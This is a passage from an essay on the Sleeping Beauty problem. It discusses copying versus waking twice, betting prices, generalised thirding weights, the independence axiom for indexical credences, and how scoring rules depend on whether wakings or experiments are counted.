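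Suppose Beauty is copied after tails instead of being woken twice, and each woman is offered a ticket that costs c dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If the women care about their total winnings, they should pay up to 2/3, as before. If they care about average winnings per person, the expected value of buying is 1/2 × (−c) + 1/2 × (1 − c), so they should pay no more than 1/2. A bookmaker who sees a woman refuse to pay more than 50 cents can't tell whether she is a causal halfer or cares about average winnings. This supports Adlam's view that a credence about which copy one is works in practice like a measure of how much one cares about each copy.

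The freedom to choose weights in generalised generalised thirding supports it too. In the square-root version of the sisters' game, one valid choice of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 that she is herself, and another gives her 1/3. Both recommend cooperating, which is the best policy. The method therefore doesn't determine how likely she really is to be Dorothea.

However, people can often make decisions without using a probability that is still meaningful. A doctor can choose the best rule for treating patients after a test by adding up the outcomes for every combination of illness and test result, without calculating how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill. If 1 per cent of people have the illness, and the test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't, that probability is about 9 per cent. A worried patient can sensibly ask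 for this figure, even though the doctor's rule doesn't use it.

A commenter on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* wondered whether, given this problem, the probabilities of ordinary observations were meaningful either. Dai thought they were, provided that what a person wants in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in another. On that view, probabilities make sense only where the independence axiom holds, and it often doesn't hold for credences about location.

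Epistemologists such as Spohn treat Beauty's credence as a belief in its own right, and ask how beliefs should change when time passes or memory fails. They need an argument that doesn't rely on bets, and measuring accuracy instead doesn't provide one automatically. Suppose someone asks Beauty at each waking for her credence in tails, q, and fines her (1 − q)² if the coin landed tails and q² if it landed heads. Over the whole experiment she can expect to pay

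1/2 × q² + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − q)²

which is lowest at q = 2/3. An evidential halfer would therefore report 2/3 while believing 1/2. If she pays only one fine per experiment, the best report is 1/2. Before we can use accuracy to decide between the two credences, we have to decide whether to count wakings or experiments, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about.

None of this affects the woman in the dark room who wakes only once, at either three or six. If she needs to leave at six to catch a bus, her credence that it is six should help her decide whether to get up. Each possible night contains exactly one decision, so halfers and thirders assign the same credences, and causal and evidential reasoners agree on what is at stake.
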